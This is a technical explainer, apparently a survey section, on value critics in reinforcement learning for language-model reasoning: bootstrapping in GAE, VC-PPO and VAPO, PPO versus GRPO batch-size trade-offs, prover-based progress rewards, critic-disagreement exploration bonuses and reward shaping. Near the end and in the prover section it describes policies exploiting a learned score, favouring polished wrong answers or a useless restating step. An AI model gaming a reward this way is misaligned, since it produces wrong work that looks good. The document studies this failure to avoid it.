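The baseline b cancels out of the expected update but affects its variance. The variance of the update from one response is 0.115 with b = 0 and 0.053 with b = 0.50, so b = 0.50 requires fewer than half as many responses for the same precision.

Full bootstrapping replaces the outcomes with the critic's scores after the step, here 0.70 and 0.30 if the critic is right. Errors in these scores cancel only if they are the same for both openings. If the critic scores the good opening at 0.25 and the clumsy one correctly at 0.30, the average update becomes 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.30) = −0.0125. Training then makes the good opening less likely, and sampling more responses makes this wrong direction more certain. If the critic scores both openings at 0.50, the update is zero.

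Settings of λ between 0 and 1 mix the two methods. The weight of the final outcome in a token's credit is λ raised to the number of remaining tokens. In the four-step example, λ = 0.95 gives the outcome a weight of 0.86 at the first step. With 100 tokens remaining, the weight is 0.006, so λ = 0.95 is close to full bootstrapping for most of a long reasoning response.

### Repairing PPO for long reasoning

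DeepSeek gave the critic's computing demands and difficulty as reasons for dropping it. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance also found problems with common PPO settings. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. With standard PPO, its responses became much shorter and it scored only 5.6% on AIME, compared with 35.8% for GRPO under the same length limit.

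One cause was the critic's starting point, often a reward model that has learned to score only complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The scores then rise as the text gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is going well. GAE adds up these rises, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit. The team attributes the shrinking responses to this bias. The other cause was using λ = 0.95 in the critic's training targets. The outcome had little effect on the targets for early tokens, so the critic learned their values mostly from its own predictions.

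VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO) first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the final outcomes of the policy's responses. When the policy starts training, the method uses GAE with λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's credit. The score on AIME rose to 41.9%. With a longer response limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, though the two scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions and programming.

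The policy did best with some bootstrapping. Its AIME score was 34.3% with λ = 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. Yuan, Yue and colleagues argue that training the critic with a different λ adds no bias to the policy's update. But their derivation removes only the baseline, which is the critic's score before the token. The critic's later scores remain in the formula, so errors in them still bias the update whenever the policy's λ is below 1.

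A month later, ByteDance built on this work in *VAPO* (2025). One addition was length-adaptive GAE, which sets

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

for a response of l tokens. A larger α means less bootstrapping. VAPO also borrowed several changes from DAPO, the refinement of GRPO, and added a small imitation loss that makes the tokens of correct responses more likely. The table shows scores on AIME 2024 for the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

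| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive GAE | 45 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54 |

Pretraining the critic mattered most by far in VAPO. VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is harder to credit to the critic, because the imitation loss accounts for up to 6 of those points. VAPO also sampled 16 responses to each problem, so it didn't use the critic to avoid sampling responses in groups.

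Length-adaptive GAE gives the outcome a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token of a long response, regardless of the response's length. VAPO used α = 0.05, so this weight was about two billionths. Early tokens still got almost all their credit from changes in the critic's score, but VAPO counted those changes over about 5% of the response, rather than the roughly 20 tokens that λ = 0.95 covers.

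VAPO did worse in a later comparison in *TPPO*, which introduced the critic that adds up changes in log-odds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, VAPO averaged 32.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary PPO averaged 34.6 and GRPO 35.4. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the three were close, at 37.6, 37.5 and 38.5. However, *TPPO* lists the adaptive λ, the imitation loss and the looser clipping in its description of the VAPO baseline, but doesn't mention pretraining the critic. If the baseline omitted pretraining, it lacked the most important part of VAPO. The result is therefore weak evidence against the full method, though it suggests that the other changes don't help much by themselves.

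### When a critic is worth its cost

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use one batch size and a few similar tasks. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026), from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, is much broader, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It varies the number of responses per update, the amount of bootstrapping and the task. Both methods use the same policy objective, so the comparison is about how they estimate credit.

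Their explanation separates noise from bias. Averaging over B responses divides the variance of the update by B but leaves the bias from bootstrapping unchanged. Common optimizers largely ignore the size of the gradient, so the researchers looked at its direction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient, with 1 meaning the same direction. Let ν be the noise scale, the variance of a single response's estimate divided by the squared length of the average update. The expected cosine for a batch is then about

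c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO with bootstrapping has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 responses per update, the expected cosines are 0.24 for PPO and 0.16 for GRPO. With 10,000, they are 0.76 and 0.85. The cosines are equal at about 4,300 responses, and above that, GRPO's updates align better with the true gradient.

Task length also matters, because one final reward multiplies every step's contribution to the gradient estimate. Wei and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the variance of a simple gradient estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The noise scale also grows at most proportionally if the true gradient doesn't shrink. A longer task may therefore need a larger batch before noise stops being the main problem.

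They tested the explanation on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (balancing a pole) and HalfCheetah (a running robot), where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. When episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average update was always further from the true direction than GRPO's, but PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons.

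Training results followed the same pattern. PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in every control setting except the shortest version of Pendulum. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. In Pendulum with heavy bootstrapping, GRPO took a lasting lead starting at 4 attempts per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and at 65,536 when they had 200. PPO was still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update in the longest HalfCheetah task with lighter bootstrapping.

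The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model as a terminal agent, which completes tasks by running commands on a computer, with up to 64 turns per task, and tested it on two benchmarks. The three PPO columns differ in α, and the leftmost uses the most bootstrapping.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
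|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1% | Not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9% | Not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
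| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9% | Not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at batches of 1,024 responses, while more lightly bootstrapped versions matched it. For terminal agents, PPO's lead was larger and lasted until the batch reached 2,048. This is consistent with GRPO needing larger batches to catch up on longer tasks, but the two settings also differ in their models and training data.

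PPO with 128 responses per update reached 33.8% on the terminal tasks using an estimated 91 hours on H100 GPUs. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 hours to reach a similar 32.9%. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours spent pretraining a critic that all the terminal PPO runs shared. Even with all 50 hours included, this PPO run took about 141 hours, or 41% of GRPO's total. But with 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy with 18% to 29% less computation.

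These savings are uncertain because each terminal result comes from a single training run. The reported error margins come from repeated tests of the finished model, and two training runs with the same settings might differ by more than those margins. Every run also made the same number of updates, so larger batches meant more data, and the experiments don't show how well GRPO would do with small batches and more updates. GRPO made 16 attempts at each task, so a batch of 128 covered only 8 tasks, compared with 128 for PPO. Some of PPO's lead may come from this variety.

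The critic may help mainly by serving as a baseline. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 used the critic only for this purpose. At every batch size, it scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of PPO with the lightest bootstrapping, where the critic also supplied some of the credit.

### One response per problem

GRPO needs several responses to each problem to compute a baseline, whereas a critic can supply a baseline for a single response. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for settings that make training with a critic stable. They started with 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on these problems, so a failure would suggest a fault in the training.

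Standard PPO collapsed even with λ = 1. It limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so the token in the earlier example can rise by only 0.02 from a probability of 0.10 but by 0.16 from 0.80. The researchers instead limited the absolute change in a token's probability, and training became stable. Lowering the policy's λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, so they used that setting to test how well the rest of the method tolerated critic errors.

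The critic had been predicting values below 0 and above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Restricting its output to the reward range stabilised training, and using the actual outcome as its target helped further. With bootstrapped targets, explained variance had risen almost to 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. Those targets included the critic's own earlier predictions, so the high explained variance mostly reflected how closely its new predictions matched its earlier ones.

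Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. When the policy solves nearly every problem, the true advantages are close to zero and the updates should shrink, but rescaling turns the remaining noise into full-sized updates. Removing the rescaling reduced overfitting in the small test but brought only modest gains on a larger data set. The final method uses length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4, which gives the outcome a weight of about 8% at the first token.

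On about 40,300 problems, the method outperformed both Dr. GRPO and a critic-based baseline that included separate λ settings and length-adaptive GAE. It beat Dr. GRPO on one of two 30-billion-parameter models and matched it on the other. All methods used the same number of responses per update, but the new method spread them over 16 times as many problems. The comparison excludes the critic's extra memory and computation, and covers only mathematics and tasks with answers graded against written criteria.

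Training on groups of attempts is a particular problem for agents, because the system has to wait for the slowest attempt at each task. The policy may change during the wait, which makes the finished attempts outdated. Hou and colleagues, whose method Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, train on each attempt as soon as it finishes. They ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. When they compute GAE, they also skip the text that tools return and link the end of one action directly to the start of the next.

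With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 128 attempts per update, this method reached 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on the harder BeyondAIME. GRPO with the same filter for outdated tokens reached 93.5% and 70.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, this method scored 29.8% and GRPO with the filter scored 27.0%. Without the filter, both GRPO and VAPO collapsed during training.

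The researchers updated the critic twice for each policy update and froze its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. With only one critic update per policy update, the score on BeyondAIME fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. When they also trained the attention layers, the AIME score fell from 97.3% to 90.6%. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each problem gave only 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. Assigning a single credit to each turn also worked less well than assigning credit to each token.

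With α = 1.5, the method gave the outcome a weight of about 0.5 at the first token, far more than VAPO's two billionths, so it relied much less on the critic's intermediate scores than VAPO did. It also used small batches and long tasks, the conditions in which Wei and colleagues found PPO strongest, so its lead over GRPO may not hold with thousands of attempts per update.

Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1. GLM-5.2 is still an exception among open models. Their results give developers who can use very large batches little reason to bring critics back. The case for critics is stronger for long agent tasks, where generating each attempt can take up most of the training budget.

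## Keeping to known solution paths or trying new ones

A value is the current policy's success rate. It doesn't account for what the policy could learn with practice, so a promising but unfamiliar approach gets a low value. Training on accurate values can therefore teach a policy to drop an approach before it has learned to use it.

### Two routes to a solution

Suppose a policy takes a familiar route on 90% of its attempts at some type of problem and succeeds on 60% of those attempts. On the other 10% it takes a new route and succeeds on 20%. The value before the choice is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56. The familiar route has an advantage of +0.04 and the new one −0.36, so training makes the new route less likely. The new route might succeed 90% of the time with practice, but that possibility doesn't affect the value.

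Training also improves how well the policy carries out each route, but the new route gains probability only once it succeeds more often than the familiar one. It has to reach that point before its share of responses falls so low that it gets little practice. At a share of 10%, 1,000 responses contain 100 attempts at the new route and about 20 successes to learn from. At 1%, they contain 10 attempts and about 2 successes.

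GRPO has no critic but treats the new route the same way. The average reward in a large group is about 0.56, so a successful attempt at the new route gets +0.44 and a failed one gets −0.56, for an average of 0.2 × 0.44 − 0.8 × 0.56 = −0.36. GRPO and PPO both estimate the direction that raises the current success rate fastest, which here means using the new route less. A critic discourages the new route further, on average, only if it scores the route too low and training bootstraps from its scores. That could easily happen, since the critic has been trained on few attempts at the route.

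### The objection from Kimi k1.5

In January 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 without a value function. Its developers hypothesised that a value function would discourage the trial and error a model needs to practise for hard problems. They imagined an unfinished solution with two possible next steps, one that leads straight to the right answer and one that contains an error. Even a perfect value function would rate the error lower, so training would penalise it, although the model could learn from noticing the error and recovering. If only the final answer earns a reward, every step of a response that recovers gets positive credit, including the error.

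The objection leaves out the fact that a value already includes the chance of recovery, as explained earlier, so training barely discourages an error that the policy usually repairs. The recovery also receives its own credit. In the divisibility example, withdrawing the false claim raises the value from 0.05 to 0.60, so training with an accurate critic encourages withdrawals as well as discouraging false claims.

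The credit a critic gives a detour that ends well depends on how much the training bootstraps. Suppose the divisibility solution is a long response with the false claim 40% of the way through, the withdrawal at 60% and the finish at the end. With exact values and the length-adaptive λ described earlier, where a larger α means less bootstrapping, the false claim gets the following credit.

| Setting | Credit for the false claim in this response | Average credit over all responses |
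|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no bootstrapping | +0.30 | −0.65 |
| α = 1.5 | +0.10 | −0.65 |
| α = 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.65 |

Only heavy bootstrapping penalises the detour almost every time. *TPPO* points out that with λ = 1, the credit of two neighbouring steps differs by exactly the change in value between them. The false claim therefore gets 0.65 less credit than the withdrawal.

The objection is partly right, because practice at recovering from errors may help later on harder problems where errors are unavoidable, and a value counts only success on the current problem. But the objection applies to training for immediate success in general, with or without a critic, since outcome rewards alone also make the error less likely on average.

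Shen and colleagues found that models that reason at length scored higher when trained with a lightly bootstrapped critic (α = 1.5) than with an updated version of GRPO, the opposite of what we would expect if critics suppressed useful trial and error. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the critic-based method averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for GRPO. With a 397-billion-parameter model, the averages on five benchmarks were 87.3 and 85.1. The methods also differed in other ways, such as the critic choosing the training problems at 35 billion parameters. The results suggest that a lightly bootstrapped critic is compatible with long reasoning, but they don't test the heavy bootstrapping that would penalise every detour.

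### Measuring progress with a second policy

If a policy's own values undersell a new route, another policy's values might not. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, score each step by how much it raises the success rate of a second policy, which they call the prover. The policy they want to improve is the base policy. They train a model to predict the prover's progress and call it a process advantage verifier. A step from prefix s to s′ then gets the score

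V(s′) + w · [ V_prover(s′) − V_prover(s) ]

where V is the base policy's value and w is a chosen weight.

Rewarding progress avoids a problem with rewarding the prover's value, which can be high because of the earlier steps rather than the step being scored. When the prover's value was used as the reward in training, the model learned to open every answer by restating the problem. This useless step would have had a progress of about zero, but it earned a high reward because a capable prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

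The same reasoning applies to search. In one of the paper's examples, a beam search holds two prefixes, with values of 0.60 and 0.30, and can keep two of the next steps. If it ranks steps by value alone, it keeps two from the better prefix, worth 0.70 and 0.55, even though the second lowered the chance of success. It drops a step from the weaker prefix that raised the value from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding half of each step's progress to its value gives that step a score of 0.60 and the step worth 0.55 a score of 0.525, so the search keeps a continuation of each prefix. If the values are exact, the step worth 0.55 is still more likely to lead to success than the one worth 0.50. Keeping two different approaches helps when the values might be wrong or when both steps from the better prefix might fail for the same reason.

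The prover has to differ from the base policy. Progress measured under the base policy is that policy's own advantage, which the outcome reward already provides on average, so adding it only rescales the update. The prover must also be neither too strong nor too weak. Given the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, a sound step doubles the first and subtracts the second to get x = 1, while a bad step claims that 10x + 9y = 25. A very strong prover solves the problem even after the bad step, and a very weak one fails even after the sound step, so with either prover both steps show zero progress. A useful prover succeeds after the sound step and fails after the bad one.

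One convenient family of provers, called best-of-K, samples K solutions from the base policy and keeps a correct one if any is correct. If the base policy's value is V, the best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V)^K. The table shows the difference in this probability between two steps.

| Base policy's values after the two steps | Difference for the base policy | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
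|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A larger K widens the differences between steps on problems that the base policy rarely solves and shrinks them on problems that it often solves, which is a reason to choose a moderate K. But a best-of-K prover's success rate always rises with V, so the prover ranks the steps from a given prefix exactly as the base policy does. It therefore can't identify a better route if the base policy succeeds less often after it. In the two-route example, best of 4 succeeds 97% of the time after the familiar route and 59% after the new one.

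### What the theorem requires

A prover with different skills can reverse the ranking. Suppose it succeeds 30% of the time after the familiar route and 90% after the new one, and takes each equally often. Its value before the choice is 0.60, so its progress is −0.30 for the familiar route and +0.30 for the new one. With w = 1, the familiar route scores 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and the new one scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so training moves towards the new route.

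Setlur and colleagues' theorem says when such a prover helps. It assumes exact values, a small learning rate and a policy that can adjust each choice separately. The gain in success from one update is then at least a positive constant times

Var(A_prover) + average of (A_prover · A)

where A is a step's advantage for the base policy and A_prover is its progress under the prover. Both terms are taken over the steps that the base policy might write. The variance measures how well the prover tells these steps apart, and the average measures how far it agrees with the base policy. By this formula, a prover that is weaker than the base policy can still improve it.

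The variance term needs correcting, however, because the published proof of this bound reverses a sign. For a small update, the performance-difference identity from the previous section makes each choice's contribution proportional to Var(A) + average of (A_prover · A), which uses the base policy's variance instead of the prover's. In the two-route example, the published expression gives 0.0324 − 0.0216 = +0.0108, a gain, while the corrected one gives 0.0144 − 0.0216 = −0.0072, a loss. The corrected result must be right here, because the update moves attempts from a route that succeeds 60% of the time to one that succeeds 20% of the time.

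The corrected formula still explains why very weak and very strong provers don't help. Progress measured under them is near zero, so the agreement term vanishes and only the ordinary update remains. The formula also shows that a prover that disagrees with the base policy lowers the success rate at first. Such exploration is worthwhile only if practice later makes the new route the better one.

A bad prover could permanently mislead the policy. The paper cites a classical result that bonuses equal to changes in a fixed score leave the best policy unchanged, but in that result each step also gets credit for all later bonuses, and these add up to the final reward minus a constant. Setlur and colleagues' update credits each step only with its own progress, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If the success rates in the example stayed at 60% and 20%, the update would keep favouring the worse route.

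### Results with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task with exact values. The policy writes ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15 and succeeds if they contain a hidden sequence. With a well-chosen prover, it reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 updates, while training on outcomes alone needed more than 10,000. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no benefit.

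They then used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search guided by the combined score was 8% to 10% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions. It matched the outcome model's accuracy at 128 solutions with 1.5 to 5 times less computation, though one passage of the paper gives the saving as 5 to 10 times. Beam search guided by the base policy's value alone needed about eight times as much computation as the combined score. With the smallest model, best of 4 was a better prover than best of 2 or best of 32. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself.

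In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model served as the prover for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter policies. They reached 25.8% and 55.7% on MATH, respectively, about 6 to 7 points more than with outcome rewards alone. The smaller policy matched the accuracy of outcome training in about one-sixth as many updates, and the larger in about one-fifth. The policies soon became stronger than the prover, but the gains persisted.

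The sixfold reduction is in the number of updates and excludes the computation used by the verifier. The smaller model needed 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations with the verifier and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ without it, a 2.4-fold reduction. Training a verifier also took over 6 million continuations, 20 for each of more than 300,000 prefixes. An entire outcome-only run needed only about 320,000 responses, if each of its 10,000 updates used 32, as the stated batch size suggests. A developer would have to reuse the verifier many times to save computation overall.

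Counting the tokens and time spent on step rewards can reverse a result. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO with and without step rewards from sampled continuations. After equal numbers of updates, the version with step rewards led by 1.5 points. It trailed by 14.3 points with equal tokens, because the continuations used 91% of its tokens, and by 7.8 points with equal training time.

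Training with a small learned critic instead of continuations came within 2 points of GRPO with the same number of tokens, but fell 0.7 to 1.2 points behind with the same training time. The step rewards measured progress under the policy itself, and Setlur and colleagues expect no benefit in that case, so the experiment doesn't test a separate prover. It does show that a lead per update may not hold when training time is equal.

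### Bonuses for disagreement among critics

A prover must already know something about the new route. Another approach is to encourage steps just because the policy has little experience with them. The most direct method counts how often the policy has been in each situation and gives a bonus for rare ones, but this is hard to do with long texts. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried grouping responses by overall meaning, but most fell into the same few groups.

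They turned to disagreement among critics instead. Their critic is one language model with K separate outputs, or heads. Each head trains on a random part of the data and predicts the value. Where data is plentiful the heads should agree, and where it is scarce they should differ. The method adds a bonus to each token's ordinary credit Â, which gives

Â + ω · min( |Â| / κ, c · B )

where B is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions after the token. The number c scales the disagreement, κ caps the bonus as a share of the ordinary credit, and ω shrinks during training. Because B depends on the chosen token, the bonus doesn't cancel as a baseline would.

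Suppose λ = 1, ω = 1 and κ = 3 for the two routes, and the heads disagree enough about the new route to reach the cap but agree completely about the familiar one. A successful attempt at the new route then gets +0.59 instead of +0.44, and a failed one gets −0.37 instead of −0.56. The average penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.18. The new route still loses probability, but more slowly, which leaves more time for practice to improve it.

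A theorem shows that if values are linear in a fixed set of features, the disagreement estimates a standard count-based bonus. In the simplest case, where every situation has its own feature, that bonus is about 1/√n after n visits. It would be 0.03 for the familiar route after 900 attempts and 0.10 for the new one after 100. A language model learns its features during training, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. As expected, the measured disagreement fell during training and was higher on unfamiliar science questions than on the training problems.

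Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks with one response per problem, and the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct (pass@16) on two competitions.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| PPO, 2 heads | 46.6 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
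| PPO, 4 heads | 48.5 | 35.5 | 45.5 |
| PPO, 8 heads | 48.1 | 46.4 | 37.1 |
| PPO, 16 heads | 48.6 | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| GRPO with a bonus for improbable responses | 50.6 | 48.5 | 42.5 |

With four or more heads, average accuracy rose by about 2 points, enough to match plain GRPO. The gains in pass@16 were uneven. Four heads added 11.8 points on AIME 2025 but lost half a point on AIME 2024, where eight did best among the head counts. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem can shift the score by 3.3 points. Giving every head all the data worked about as well as giving each one half, so the heads may not need to learn from different samples. GRPO with a bonus that needs no critic had the highest average accuracy and the best pass@16 on AIME 2024.

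Disagreement between critics can also mean that they are wrong. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) use disagreement to decide where not to encourage exploration. They train two critics, each much smaller than the policy, on different responses to the same problems. Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. Liu and colleagues withhold this bonus where the critics disagree most, because they found that these places often contain improbable text unrelated to the reasoning. They also drop the ordinary credit where the critics agree most, arguing that the policy has little left to learn there.

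Their full method outperformed PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter model and by about 3% with two larger ones. The two approaches are partly compatible, since both keep learning from outcomes where the critics disagree, but only one directs the policy to seek out such places. Disagreement between critics doesn't show whether a passage is a new idea or a digression.

### Choosing what to practise

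A critic can also help exploration by selecting starting points for attempts. *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay* (2025) observes that policies stop revisiting workable ideas as training goes on. Its method uses a value model to find promising unfinished solutions early in training and stores them for the policy to continue later. In the two-route example, 100 restarts just after the choice of the new route provide as much practice on that route as 1,000 complete responses, and restarts work no matter how unlikely the policy is to choose the route itself. The critic still has to identify a prefix with a value of 0.20, and the paper acknowledges that value models may be inaccurate early in training, when the method relies on them.

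Shen and colleagues use the critic to choose whole problems before the policy writes anything. They combine its prediction for the bare problem with the record of past attempts to estimate a success rate p, and accept the problem with probability

a + (1 − a) · 4p(1 − p)

Problems that the policy solves half the time (p = 0.5) are always accepted. The constant a ensures that very hard problems can still be accepted. With a = 0.1, a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time has a 17% chance of acceptance. Selecting problems this way gave better results than drawing them uniformly, both with one response per problem and with several.

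Singh and colleagues tested a similar filter with equal token budgets. Before each update, a small critic predicted the policy's chance of success on 24 problems. The policy then trained on the six with predictions closest to one-half, plus two others chosen at random. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.8 with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The filter helped mainly when the policy was likely to fail on most of the candidates, because it then favoured problems the policy had a better chance of solving. With the smaller model, pass@8 also rose by 0.9 points, so the gain wasn't confined to the most likely answer. But the lead mostly disappeared after twice as much training, and raising GRPO's initial learning rate gave nearly the same result.

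### Whether training narrows the range of solutions

A policy can become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Suppose the familiar path never solves a certain problem and a new one solves it 20% of the time. If the policy tries the new path on 10% of attempts, each response has a 2% chance of being correct, and the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct (pass@64) is 73%. If training cuts the new path's share to 1% of attempts, these chances fall to 0.2% and 12%. Because average accuracy barely changes when this happens, researchers track pass@k with a large k, along with entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are.

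Training without a critic can narrow the range of solutions a model produces. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how repeated GRPO updates concentrate the policy's probabilities, and cites earlier work in which GRPO improved single-response accuracy but lowered pass@k below that of the untrained model. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that even correct solutions became less varied. It measured variety as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. On this measure, a method that spreads probability evenly over correct solutions scored 45% higher than GRPO on AIME problems and 13% higher on MATH.

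An accurate critic wouldn't prevent this loss. Suppose a policy takes one correct route 45% of the time, another correct route 5% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both correct routes have an advantage of +0.50. In the standard parameterisation, an update raises each route's score in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. That product is 0.225 for the common route and 0.025 for the rare one, so the update favours the common route even more, although both are equally good.

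The available comparisons don't show that ordinary PPO preserves more variety than GRPO. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, PPO's pass@16 was 5.9 points lower than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and 5.5 points lower on AIME 2025, a difference of fewer than two problems on each test. PPO was also less accurate with a single response. Both methods scored far higher than the untrained model, which may have failed partly because it didn't follow the expected answer format. The critic's design may matter more than its presence. The cumulative critic in *TPPO* kept outcomes open for longer than a standard one, and entropy fell more slowly.

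Higher entropy alone is a poor sign of useful exploration. When Singh and colleagues gave their step rewards a large weight, entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy became more random without finding more solutions. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, methods that encourage entropy did not reliably increase the variety of correct solutions.

Setlur and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that step-by-step credit can widen the range. Their 2-billion-parameter policy trained on outcomes had lower pass@k than the model before reinforcement learning once k reached 64. The policy trained with a process advantage verifier stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-trained one at every k up to 128. Combined with guided search, it also solved problems the original model had missed in 256 attempts. Both runs used a critic as a baseline, so the baseline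 alone didn't stop the narrowing. The difference came from rewarding progress under another policy. However, responses had at most 512 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect holds for models that already explore and backtrack over thousands of tokens.

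## Using the critic's prediction as the reward

Process advantage verifiers make a learned score part of what the policy maximises. Using a critic only as a baseline does not change the goal, so the policy still learns to produce correct answers. If the critic's score replaces the answer check, the policy learns to produce high-scoring responses, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose a critic gives 0.80 to a finished solution with the correct answer, 30, and 0.90 to a polished solution with a wrong answer. If the critic's score is the reward, the wrong solution gets a higher reward than the correct one, and training makes it more common. Using the critic as a baseline avoids this, because the wrong solution still gets a reward of 0 and training makes it rarer.

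### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

A critic's scores can enter the reward without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for bonuses based on any fixed function Φ of the prefix, which they call a potential. Each step receives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. (The general formula multiplies the first term by the discount γ, which is 1 here.) The potential must be zero once the response has ended. The potentials in between then cancel, like the values in the divisibility example, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the bare problem. The policy can't change the problem, so all responses to it lose the same amount and their order stays the same.

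This holds even if the potential is badly wrong. In the table, the problem alone has a potential of 0.50, while the false claim of 75 has a potential of 0.90, which is too high. One solution withdraws the claim and reaches the right answer, and the other stops with a wrong answer.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Bonus if the solution recovers | Bonus if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good setup | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
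| False claim | 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Withdrawal | 0.60 | −0.30 | |
| End of the response | 0 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Sum of the bonuses | | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total with the outcome reward | | +0.50 | −0.50 |

The correct solution still leads by exactly 1, as it would without the bonuses.

If each step gets credit for all later rewards, its credit is R − Φ(s), the outcome minus the potential before the step. With the critic's score as the potential, this equals the credit PPO assigns at λ = 1 with the critic as a baseline. Shaping therefore adds nothing in that setting, but it can speed up methods that learn from their own value estimates. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several such methods, adding shaping bonuses leads to the same updates as leaving them out and starting from value estimates based on the potential.

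The potential must be zero at the end of a response, which is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the potentials are kept and there is no discounting, the first exit is worth 1,000 and the second 110, so the learner picks the exit with the lower reward. A response that hits the length limit has also ended, so its potential must be zero too. If the critic's last score stays in the sum, the policy is again rewarded for ending on text that the critic overrates.

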